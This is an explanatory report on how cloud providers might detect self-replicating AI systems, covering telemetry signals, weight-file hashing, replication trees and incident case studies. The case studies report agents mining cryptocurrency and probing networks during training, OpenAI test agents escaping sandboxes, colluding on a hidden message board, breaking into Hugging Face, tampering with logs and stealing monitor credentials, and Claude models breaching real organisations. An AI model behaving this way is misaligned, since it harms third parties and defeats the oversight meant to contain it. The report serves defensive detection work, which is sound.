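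The alerts appear in the customer's own Security Command Center, where staff with the right permissions can read them. This helps if a self-replicating system has broken into a company's machines, because the company wants to know and can act. But if the system, or a person who released it, rented the machine, the alert goes to the account that caused the problem. To catch that customer, the provider would need to run detectors that alert its own staff and that the customer can't turn off, and whether it may lawfully do so is a separate question.

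### What encryption hides

Encryption limits what a provider can see, but different kinds hide different things. Encrypting network traffic hides the content of messages but not their addresses, timing or volume. Encrypting a disk hides the files on it. Google's scanner, for example, doesn't support disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. Neither kind of encryption hides what is in a machine's memory, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt data before working on it.

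Confidential computing closes that gap. In outline, it works as follows.

1. The customer rents a machine whose processor supports confidential computing. The processor holds an encryption key for that machine, which the provider's software can't read.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and produces a signed statement of the result. This is called attestation.
3. The customer checks the statement. If it shows the expected software, the customer sends over the private data, or the key that unlocks it.
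4. The processor decrypts the data only inside itself and encrypts it again before writing it to memory. A hypervisor that reads the memory gets scrambled data.

The chips that run an AI model need similar protection, because the model's weights and prompts pass through them. Heim and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 among the chips that have it. AWS offers attestation and machines with their own memory-encryption keys. Google has a similar product, Confidential VM, and Google's own memory scanner can't read the memory of those machines.

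The provider still runs the building, the network and the billing system. Suppose a replica of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model is running on a confidential machine with two H100s. The provider knows which account ordered the machine, when it started and what it costs. It can see that about 119 GB arrived shortly afterwards, which would take about a minute and a half at 10 gigabits per second. It can also see how the machine's power use changes and which addresses it contacts. Depending on the hardware, the provider may lose access to some detailed chip readings. It can't tell from any of this that the file was Qwen or that the prompt included an instruction for the model to copy itself.

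Attestation could also help the provider, because customers might use it to prove facts about their work, as Heim and colleagues hope. They wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. A voluntary scheme would do little to help a provider find replicas, since anyone running one would have no reason to take part. But if most customers proved what they were running, the provider would have fewer unexplained machines to investigate.

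## Which signals would point to a self-replicating AI system?

A replica would leave traces at every stage of its operation on rented hardware, but ordinary customers leave nearly all of the same traces. Air and colleagues name four signals a defender could look for: large file transfers, unusual patterns of chip use, newly started inference servers, and network scanning, in which a machine contacts many addresses to find others it can reach. They also point out that large transfers and inference servers are routine for anyone who works with AI. A file that matches model weights that shouldn't be on the machine would be harder to explain as ordinary use, as would a record showing that each machine set up the next.

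Harmless programs that behave like AI agents can cause false alarms. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to detect AI agents that employees run without permission. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. They ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times each on one Windows workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checked which service was at the other end of the connection, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

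The test was small, and the detector ran inside the machine, where a cloud provider normally can't look. Still, it suggests that identifying files and connections will help a provider more than monitoring how busy a machine is.

### The life of one replica

The table follows a weight-carrying replica from the account to the next copy.

| Stage | Measurable signal | Who can see it | Innocent lookalike |
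|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens or takes over an account | A new account orders AI chips at once, or an old one logs in from an unfamiliar address | Provider or marketplace | A start-up's first order, or an employee on a trip |
| The account creates a machine | An order in the control-plane log | Provider or marketplace | Software that adds machines when traffic rises |
| The weights arrive | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes come in, often in one burst | The networks at both ends | A customer downloading an open model or moving a dataset |
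| An inference server starts | Chip memory fills and power use rises | Provider, if it records chip readings | Any customer starting a model |
| The model runs without outside users | The chip is busy but few connections come in | Provider, if it compares chip readings with flow records | An overnight job on a pile of documents |
| The machine contacts or creates the next one | A large file goes out, the machine contacts many new addresses, or it orders another machine | The networks at both ends, and the control plane if there is an order | Backups, security scans and routine software deployment |

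A customer who rents a server to run an open-weight model also produces the signals in the first four rows, in the same order and perhaps within the same hour. Only the signals in the last two rows begin to distinguish a replica from that customer.

The account signals describe the customer and would look much the same for a fraudster who wanted the chips to mine cryptocurrency. A system that breaks into running machines skips the first two stages.

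When a system orders its own machines, the order alone is weak evidence of self-replication. Liu and colleagues set one of their replication tests in load balancing, where healthy software also adds machines. A provider could learn more by checking whether the number of machines falls again when traffic does, because ordinary scaling software removes unneeded machines to save the customer money.

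The start of the inference server is easy to see from inside the machine but hard to identify from outside. Air and colleagues' agents installed vLLM, a popular free inference program, and then sent the new copy a few test questions. A provider that records chip readings would see the memory fill up. But by default vLLM reserves most of a chip's memory whatever the size of the model, so the reading doesn't show which model is running. The replicas also had no standard layout that a scanner could search for, because the agents chose different folders, start-up scripts and configuration formats from one run to the next.

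Failed attempts also leave traces. Qwen3.6 27B got its weights onto the target in 27 runs but started an inference server in only 16. In the other 11, a provider would have seen a very large file arrive but no model start running. Frequent failures therefore give the provider more chances to notice a system than its number of working copies suggests.

Once the model is running, power and chip readings can help rule out training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that chip utilisation during training is often near 80% for days or months. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare and inference left about 21%.

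Much of the research on classifying workloads isn't meant to detect self-replicating AI. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a dataset of 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. The researchers want to catch secret training, so they disguised 59 of the training jobs as something else. A replica would fall into the inference class, which they treat as harmless for this purpose.

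A replica might stand out because it has no outside users. A company's chatbot receives requests from its users, and its chips get busier when more requests arrive. One public dataset from Microsoft's Azure cloud contains more than 44 million requests over nine days, or about 57 a second. A replica gets its requests from the harness on the same machine, so they never cross the provider's network.

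Traffic totals won't reveal the difference, because text takes up little space. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, estimates that a highly active agent could write more than 5 million tokens a day. At about four bytes per token, that is 20 MB, or one seven-thousandth of a 140 GB weight file. The provider would instead have to count incoming connections in its flow records and compare the number with the load on the chips.

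A machine that stays busy without visitors could be running a replica, but a researcher testing a model overnight or a company using one to summarise its archive would look the same. Those jobs usually end, so a machine that stays busy for weeks is harder to explain. By then, however, a self-replicating system would have had plenty of time to spread.

The last stage is more informative. An inference machine normally receives one very large file and then sends out only text. If it later sends out a file of about the same size, the provider has more reason to investigate than when the first file arrived. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine in this way. In a smaller share, the agent found the model on Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, and downloaded it from there. In that case, the first machine sends out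 very little, and the download to the new machine looks like any customer's.

A repaired security flaw could be another sign. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees suggested that after breaking into a machine, an agent would probably repair the flaw it had used, to keep other intruders out. The Welchia worm, written in 2003, installed Microsoft's patch on the machines it infected, so the paper is wrong to claim that this behavior has no direct parallel among human attackers.

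### How long the weights take to arrive

The arrival of the weights is the easiest of these signals to measure, provided that the provider measures often enough. File sizes are in bytes and network speeds are in bits, so

transfer time in seconds = file size in gigabytes × 8 ÷ speed in gigabits per second.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Transferring it at 10 gigabits per second takes 140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds. GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's tests, takes up over 1 TB at full precision, according to Tom's Hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 372 GB, which would transfer at 1 gigabit per second in about 50 minutes (372 × 8 = 2,976 seconds).

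| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 GB (27 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 108 seconds | 11 seconds | 1 second |
| 140 GB (70 billion parameters at 16 bits) | 19 minutes | 112 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 372 GB (744 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |

These are the shortest possible times. The slowest link on the route sets the speed, and transfers between continents often run well below the speed a customer pays for. Some of Air and colleagues' runs failed because the transfer timed out.

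How often a provider must measure depends on what it measures. If it takes a snapshot of the current network speed every five minutes, a 112-second transfer has a 37% chance of being under way during one of them (112 ÷ 300). With hourly snapshots, the chance is 3%. The 50-minute transfer would show up in nine or ten of the five-minute snapshots. Canale and Soulis had the same problem with their detector, which took snapshots of a laptop and detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan out of three.

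A counter that adds up all traffic always includes a 140 GB model file, but averaging over a long period can hide the burst. If the file arrives within one five-minute period, the average speed for that period is 3.7 gigabits per second, which stands out. The average falls to 0.31 gigabits per second over an hour and 0.013 over a day, which could just as well come from a modest, continuous stream of traffic. A provider that bills by the month therefore has the total but can't tell from it whether a model arrived. If the provider read the counter every minute, the 112-second burst would span two or three readings and be clearly visible.

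Flow records are better still because they list each transfer separately. To save effort, many networks record only a sample of packets, the small units in which data travels, but this has little effect on detecting large files. At 1,500 bytes per packet, a 140 GB transfer takes about 93 million packets, so a network that records one in a thousand would log about 93,000 of them. The roughly 50 KB of text that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another fits into 34 packets, and the same network would have about a 3% chance of recording any of them.

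So frequent measurement helps a provider find systems that carry their own weights, but does very little against agents that depend on an API. It also gives staff little time to respond. At 10 gigabits per second, the 140 GB transfer would take about two minutes and could finish before anyone read an alert. Air and colleagues' agents took only 30 to 60 minutes to complete a whole replication. Air and colleagues compare this with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which the security firm Mandiant puts at 10 days, long enough for 240 to 480 successive replications.

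### Matching the file to a known model

If the customer lets the provider read the file, the provider can try to identify it by computing its hash, the short fingerprint that Google's memory scanner also relies on, and looking it up in a list of hashes of known weight files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Two different files practically never have the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is close to proof that the files are identical. The provider needs only the list of hashes, so a developer could share the hash of a private model without revealing the model.

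Hash matching fails if the file differs in any way. Changing a single bit changes about half the bits of the hash, and the new hash doesn't show that the two files were nearly the same. Routine changes to a model affect far more than one bit. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 rewrites the entire file, and further training alters numbers throughout it. Even saving the same numbers in another format produces a new hash, although the model behaves the same.

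A provider could hash the file in blocks, so that unchanged parts still match. This would help if someone had split the file differently or added to it, but not if they had trained the model further. However, one popular way of customising a model stores the changes in a small separate file and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the large file still matches.

Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 Hugging Face collections of open-weight models with weakened safety training, which users had downloaded 43.1 million times. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. A list of hashes from official releases would miss all of these models. A provider could download the public variants and add their hashes, but not those of unpublished ones.

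How much a match would prove depends on whose weights they are. If the file is an open model such as Qwen, the provider learns only which model the customer runs, and thousands of innocent customers have the same file. Bollinger and colleagues point out that security teams have long used hashes to recognise malware, but that an AI system working with legitimate tools may have no malicious file to find.

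The developer of a model with private weights runs them on a limited set of machines and knows which ones. A match on any other machine would mean that the model had leaked or been stolen, whether or not an AI system did the copying, so there would be almost no innocent matches. An agent built on a leading commercial model would produce this kind of match if it took its own weights with it.

Timing is less of a problem than with transfers. Training changes the weights, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, but inference does not. A file that the provider missed on arrival would still match a week later if it were still on the disk. The main obstacle is reading the file, since customers can refuse permission or encrypt the disk with their own keys.

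### A family tree of machines

A provider can also record how each machine was set up, without inspecting its contents. Two kinds of record can link a parent machine to a child. The control-plane log may show that the order for a new machine came from an existing machine's address. Flow records may show that one machine sent another a very large file shortly before the second machine's chips became busy.

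A single link of either kind is common, but it becomes suspicious when the child then does the same thing. For example, machine A might send a 119 GB file to machine B, B's chips become busy, and an hour later B sends a file of the same size to machine C. C is then a grandchild of A. A self-replicating system produces grandchildren because every copy can make more copies. A company that installs a model on a hundred machines usually does so from one place, which gives one parent with a hundred children and no grandchildren.

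Ordinary systems sometimes produce deep trees too. Some large clusters pass files from machine to machine because that is faster than sending them all from one source. The program that manages a cluster may also run on a rented machine that another program created. But these trees normally stay within one customer's account and stop growing when every machine has what it needs. A chain that passes through the accounts of several unrelated customers has far fewer ordinary explanations, and a system that spreads by breaking in would produce one. Providers could check their own logs to see how deep ordinary trees go before setting an alarm.

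In the international chain in Air and colleagues' experiment, the first machine was at Hyperstack in Canada, the next two were at Spheron in the United States and Finland, and the last was at JarvisLabs in India. Spheron was at one or both ends of all three hops, so it could have reconstructed the whole chain if it kept flow records for both of its machines. Hyperstack and JarvisLabs would each have seen one unremarkable connection, outgoing for Hyperstack and incoming for JarvisLabs. If a fourth company had hosted one of the two middle machines, no single company would have had records of all three hops.

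The tree also takes time to appear. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, so the first grandchild would have appeared after about 1 hour and 47 minutes. If every copy kept making another at that pace, there would be four copies by then and 1,024 after nine hours. That rate assumes an unlimited supply of suitable machines, which Air and colleagues consider the scarcest resource.

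A family tree of replicas would still be useful if it came too late to prevent the first copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding the hardware on which a rogue AI is running, for example through its IP address, could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Once a provider has found one replica by any means, it can follow the links to that replica's parent and children. These links are weaker when each new machine downloads its weights from a public site, because the parent then leaves only the small connection over which it sent the instructions.

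For API-dependent agents, the file transfers are too small to link machines reliably, so the tree of machines depends on the control-plane log. Canale and Soulis observe a related pattern inside the machine, where a working agent often appears as a tree of programs in which the harness starts a command line, which then starts other tools. One of their detector's rules looks for a program that contacts a model and has a command line among its descendants. The rule misses agents whose tools run within the main program, and a provider could apply it only where the customer had agreed to monitoring inside the machine.

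### What outsiders could detect

All of these signals come from records that providers keep private. Bollinger and colleagues, a group in Arcadia Impact's AI governance programme, asked how much someone could detect without those records. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 people with backgrounds in AI security, cybersecurity, AI safety research and open-source intelligence (gathering evidence from public sources).

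The paper sorts traces into three tiers by the access an investigator needs. Open traces are available to anyone. Semi-open traces require access to a platform or a network, and closed traces require internal access, a legal order or physical access to the machine. The paper lists 12 traces and rates how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal. The last column of the table is inferred from what providers normally record, not taken from the paper.

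| Trace | Feasibility | Value | In a cloud provider's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of an AI system disobeying or manipulating people | High | High | No |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High | No |
| Outbound traffic to the servers of companies that run models | Medium | High | Yes |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High | No |
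| Unexpected outside connections, or replication across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Yes |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | No |
| Activity in public code collections, including leaked keys | High | Medium | No |
| Reports in databases of AI incidents | High | Medium | No |
| Suppliers' security and the components in their software | Medium | Medium | No |
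| Habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium | Partly |
| Odd decisions, such as carrying out a whole attack without outside help | Medium | Medium | Rarely |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Yes |

The two traces with high ratings in both columns can be seen only by inspecting what an AI system writes or does, which cloud providers ordinarily avoid. The three traces that would appear in a provider's records are traffic to model companies, replication and continuous activity. Continuous activity has the lowest value of the three because an agent could easily limit its activity to office hours.

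Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of monitoring replication as low because the evidence is mostly private. They suggest checking two public sources, stored records of which internet names pointed to which addresses and logs of the security certificates that websites use. A replica may not appear in either. In Air and colleagues' chain, each machine had the next one's address in a local file, so the agent didn't have to look up a public name. Copying files between servers also doesn't require a website certificate. Bollinger and colleagues write in their summary that existing open-source methods can monitor for replication, which is hard to reconcile with their low rating.

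With regulatory access, the rating rises to high. Providers already have that kind of access to their own networks, so the finding favours monitoring by providers. But access only solves the problem of getting the records. A regulator with the same flow records would still find innocent activity that resembles a self-replicating AI system. One interviewee, a security engineer, said that attempts to flag unusual activity automatically had never really succeeded, though other interviewees considered this the most practical method. The ratings are also the researchers' working judgements, and there is no confirmed case of an escaped AI system to test them on. The study proposes an international monitoring body, partly because no single organisation holds all the evidence.

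### Is traffic to model companies the best place to look?

Bollinger and colleagues put more weight on outbound traffic to inference endpoints, the addresses where companies that run models receive requests. They call it the most reliable structural detection point currently available. Only a few providers run the most capable models, they argue, and an agent has to send a request to one of them for every step of its reasoning. It must keep contacting those addresses even if it disguises the rest of its activity. They also expect models to gain more of their ability from longer computation while answering, which would make access to a lot of inference more valuable to an agent than a stolen copy of the weights.

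The claim comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, who called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The director also said that a system with leading capabilities needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word.

The argument is largely sound for an API-dependent agent, because the agent can't work without contacting a model, and both its host and the model company can record the contact. But a lot of ordinary software contacts the same addresses. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone isn't a reliable signal and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out. They estimate that a highly active agent would spend about $75 a day on a model, which is no more than many small businesses might spend.

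Recognising the endpoint is also difficult. Canale and Soulis built a 184-entry catalogue of services that provide models. Some of these services resell hundreds of models from many companies, so the traffic goes to the reseller whichever model the agent uses. Private relays pass requests on under an unrelated name. Other services share a content-delivery network, a set of servers that also handles traffic for unrelated websites. In those cases, the researchers could identify the service only during the one to five minutes that the laptop kept a record of looking up its name. A cloud provider would have a similar problem unless it logged the names its customers looked up.

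A system that carries its own weights leaves nothing to monitor at the endpoint, because its harness sends requests to an inference server on the same machine. Air and colleagues report that their replicas had no outside dependencies once the transfer was complete. They ran on two H100s or a single A100, far below the interviewee's minimum.

The interviewee could reply that such models aren't among the most capable. Anthropic's tests offer some support for this, since the smaller open-weight models needed GLM-5.2 to direct them. But GLM-5.2 is itself free to download, and at 4 bits per parameter its weights fit on five 80 GB chips. The interviewee may well be right that a highly capable model needs eight chips or more, but an agent wouldn't necessarily have to send its requests to a model company. Eight chips make up one ordinary AI server, which anyone with an account and enough money can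 rent. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster nobody monitors.

Anthropic's test also included a mix of the two types, in which GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and directed the copying on eight imitation devices. Traffic between the server and the devices would be visible on a network, but the server's address wouldn't be on any list of model companies' addresses. The provider hosting the server would see a busy chip receiving requests from many machines, as it would with a popular chatbot. A check for models without outside users would miss the system, because its other machines would look like outside users.

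## How have misbehaving agents and hijacked machines been noticed so far?

People have mostly noticed misbehaving agents through side effects such as forbidden network traffic, a crashed server or odd use of a login. Warnings often came early, but staff explained them away or didn't connect them. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, which shut them out a week before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

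None of the known cases has been confirmed as self-replication. They show how companies notice agents that break rules, but a quiet replica would leave fewer signs.

### A firewall alert during training

*Let It Flow* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Alibaba trained ROME, an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer, such as writing software. The agent practised in many sandboxes (isolated environments). During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported traffic from the training servers that broke its security rules. Some of the traffic came from attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining (performing huge numbers of calculations to earn digital coins), neither of which anyone had asked the agent to do.

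The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code and used tools. The paper doesn't say how long the traffic had gone on before the first alert.

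This is the clearest example of a cloud provider's own equipment exposing a misbehaving agent. The firewall could only show which servers the traffic came from, so the researchers needed the training records to trace it to the agent. Alibaba had both the alerts and the records because it develops models and rents out servers. An independent provider would have had only the alerts, but it could still have warned its customer. That would probably have been enough here, since the researchers wanted to find the cause.

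### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolated environments to contain them. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find solutions to the test there.

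*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view based on six days at OpenAI. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

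The table lists the main warnings in order.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research network | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
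| 5 July | An internal store of software packages had stopped working | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Staff found an unauthorised account, rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Several security signals that together pointed to an intrusion | Hugging Face | It cut off the agents' network access |
| 19 July | Unusual requests under the software store's identities | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
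| 20 July | Hugging Face logins in files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI | It contacted Hugging Face, and the companies connected their investigations |

In a port sweep, a machine tries many connections to find services it can reach. Air and colleagues list this kind of network scanning among the signs of a self-replicating system, and on 27 June the sign worked as intended. But the agents were taking part in a hacking test, which gave the staff a plausible explanation for the sweep. The staff also found that the agents were using the software store as a message board, and still let the test run. Better detection would not have helped much at this point, because the staff had already found the right agents.

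The next alert came when the agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working, and staff repairing it found signs of a break-in. By then, agents had held administrator access for nearly nine days. A less active group might have kept it for longer.

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its next alert eleven and a half days later. That is close to Mandiant's 10-day median for companies detecting an intrusion. This time, the tool flagged unusual activity under the identities that the software store used to make requests to other systems. Cloud providers keep comparable records in their control-plane logs, so this alert is more relevant to them than the outage.

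Even then, OpenAI did not know that the activity was connected to Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in three days earlier. Staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and when they asked the company to cancel them, they learned that it had already cancelled two while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its role.

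Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI had disputed parts of a Reuters report, which said it noticed the problem only well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI's own timeline supports the report's main point, since the last recorded action at Hugging Face was on 13 July and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

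OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate in its report. A cloud provider couldn't use this method on ordinary rented machines, because it doesn't normally see what its customers' models write.

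### How the victim noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real problems from routine noise in its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in.

Hugging Face's later and more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appears less favourable to its defences. According to a summary by the technology company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. Both accounts can be right if the signals were connected only near the end. The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's production machines on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. Their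 last recorded action was 46 hours later, on Monday, after the security team had cut their access.

Two days is quick compared with the usual time to detect an intrusion, but the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one production machine to administrator access on several groups of machines. On the Saturday, they carried out 7,677 recorded actions, or more than five a minute. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had delayed the response.

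After the company learned of the break-in, it used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. This took hours, and the company estimates that it would usually take days. Commercial models refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to noze, network flow logs also showed that the agents had not copied an internal database in bulk.

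That last finding suggests that flow records could help detect AI systems that carry their weights with them. A large transfer leaves a clear record, so the absence of one is some evidence that no such transfer took place. The content of the logs was harder to use. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their data. Investigators recovered the rest after working out the encoding. The evidence was in the logs throughout the attack, but an automatic search for passwords would have missed most of it.

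### What the hosting companies saw

The agents also used cloud companies' machines. On 9 July, they broke into a customer's sandbox at Modal Labs, a cloud provider in New York, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had left the sandbox open for anyone on the internet to run code in it, and that Modal's own platform was secure.

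OpenAI's report mentions no alarm at Modal, though Modal may have noticed more than the report describes. An alarm would have been hard to justify from outside the sandbox, because the customer's service was meant to run strangers' code. The agents' first commands would have looked like ordinary use, and only later activity, such as connections to Hugging Face's private network, might have stood out.

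An earlier episode more closely resembled how a self-replicating system might get a machine through someone else's account. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run found six Hugging Face login tokens whose owners had exposed them online, and used them to set up a small web program on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and its report mentions no alarm at Hugging Face at the time. To Hugging Face, it would have looked like an existing user starting a small program, which thousands of people do there.

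Agents also created network equipment in OpenAI's own public cloud account on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring tool had already raised an alert that day, and the report again mentions no warning from the cloud provider. The hosts had relevant records in each episode, but the published accounts credit only one of them, Hugging Face in July, with discovering the agents on its machines.

The incident does offer one argument for monitoring by providers. According to Greenblatt, some agents tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating from the program that scored the test. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it found changed the records its monitors used. On 19 July, however, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. An agent that controls a customer's systems may therefore be able to interfere with the customer's monitoring. It would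 have much more trouble changing flow records or billing data that the cloud provider keeps on separate equipment.

### How close was this to self-replication?

Some descriptions of the intrusion sound like self-replication. Hugging Face called the agents' control system "self-migrating", and noze described a group of programs that restarted themselves across eleven machines. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

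But the programs that spread were small scripts that checked a public page for new commands every few seconds and sent back the results. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI's report describes no copying of model weights. Michael Bailey, the worm researcher who commented on Anthropic's study, expects real AI-driven attacks to work in a similar way.

A provider looking for large file transfers or new inference servers would have missed these scripts. It might have noticed the regular requests for commands, though software that checks for updates also makes regular requests. A list of suspicious addresses would have helped little because, as noze points out, the agents communicated through reputable public services.

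The agents also had a different goal from an agent trying to spread, which would have had a reason to install itself in more places. They used their access to Hugging Face to look for solutions to a test, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. The models themselves remained where OpenAI could shut them down.

### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

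After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of how to contain and respond to such agents, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which the model could have had internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

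The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. They treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and in one case a model published a malicious software package.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a report by Anadolu Agency, dates the tests back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, so the earliest one may have taken about three months to discover. The immediate failure was that nobody had checked whether the test environment was really offline. An alert triggered whenever a supposedly offline machine contacted the internet could have caught the problem without any need to judge the agent's behaviour.

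A cloud provider can seldom use such a simple rule, because most customers' machines are supposed to have internet access. But a customer could tell its provider that certain machines should never connect to the outside, and any such connection from them would be worth investigating. ROME's firewall worked similarly, comparing traffic with rules about what the training servers were allowed to do.

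Anthropic's search also shows the value of keeping old records. Anthropic found six runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500, only after learning from another company's incident what to look for. A cloud provider that had kept its logs could likewise search them for other self-replicating systems once it learned how one behaved.

Outsiders sometimes find what the companies involved have missed. In another case, outside researchers discovered that agents were using an abandoned wiki. Unusual activity can easily go unnoticed on a neglected site because no active owner is there to complain. The case is an example of what Bollinger and colleagues call an open trace.

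### Why mining is easier to recognise than inference

Cloud providers have much more experience with criminals who hijack customers' machines to mine cryptocurrency at the customers' expense. Google's November 2021 *Threat Horizons* report found that 86% of the compromised machines it examined were used for mining, though it examined only 50. In 58% of the mining cases with a known timeline, the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in.

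Those numbers measure how fast the hijackers worked, which is easier to reconstruct than how long a typical miner ran before a provider stopped it. Google's memory scanner gives a rough idea of how quickly a provider could detect a miner, since a known mining program could run for about half an hour between scans, but that isn't a measured detection time.

Besides the familiar software that hijackers install, other features make mining easy to recognise. A miner repeats one type of calculation with different inputs, usually at full load for as long as it can. Most miners also join a pool, a service that distributes the work and shares out the earnings, so the machine has to stay in contact with it. Security companies keep lists of pool addresses, and unencrypted messages between miner and pool have a recognisable format.

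The most important difference between cryptocurrency mining and inference is that few honest customers mine on rented cloud machines, because the rent usually costs more than the coins are worth. A provider that detects mining therefore has good reason to suspect a hijacking, even if it knows nothing else about the account. Inference isn't suspicious in itself, because it is one of the main reasons customers rent AI chips.

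In the ROME case, the firewall flagged traffic that looked like mining, among other things. If the agent had instead used the same chips to run another copy of a model, that alert would probably not have appeared. Its attempts to reach other machines on the internal network might still have exposed it.

### Stolen accounts that run language models

A newer crime is closer to what a self-replicating system might do. Criminals steal the login to someone's cloud account and use it to run language models at the owner's expense, often to resell the access. The security company Sysdig described this in 2024, named it LLMjacking, and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

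A sum like that is hard to overlook, and the account owner may notice it on the bill even if the provider misses the change in usage. The criminals typically use the provider's managed model service, so the provider can also see when an account that had never used a model suddenly sends thousands of requests.

A weight-carrying replica on a stolen account would be much harder to notice. At the prices Air and colleagues give, two H100s cost $120 to $192 a day, less than a two-hundredth of Sysdig's figure. For a company that already spends $100,000 a month on cloud computing, one replica would increase the bill by 4% to 6%, which could pass for normal variation. The company might notice sooner if it had never rented AI chips before, or if the order came from somewhere it has no staff. If the replica kept copying itself within the account, each new machine would add to the bill.

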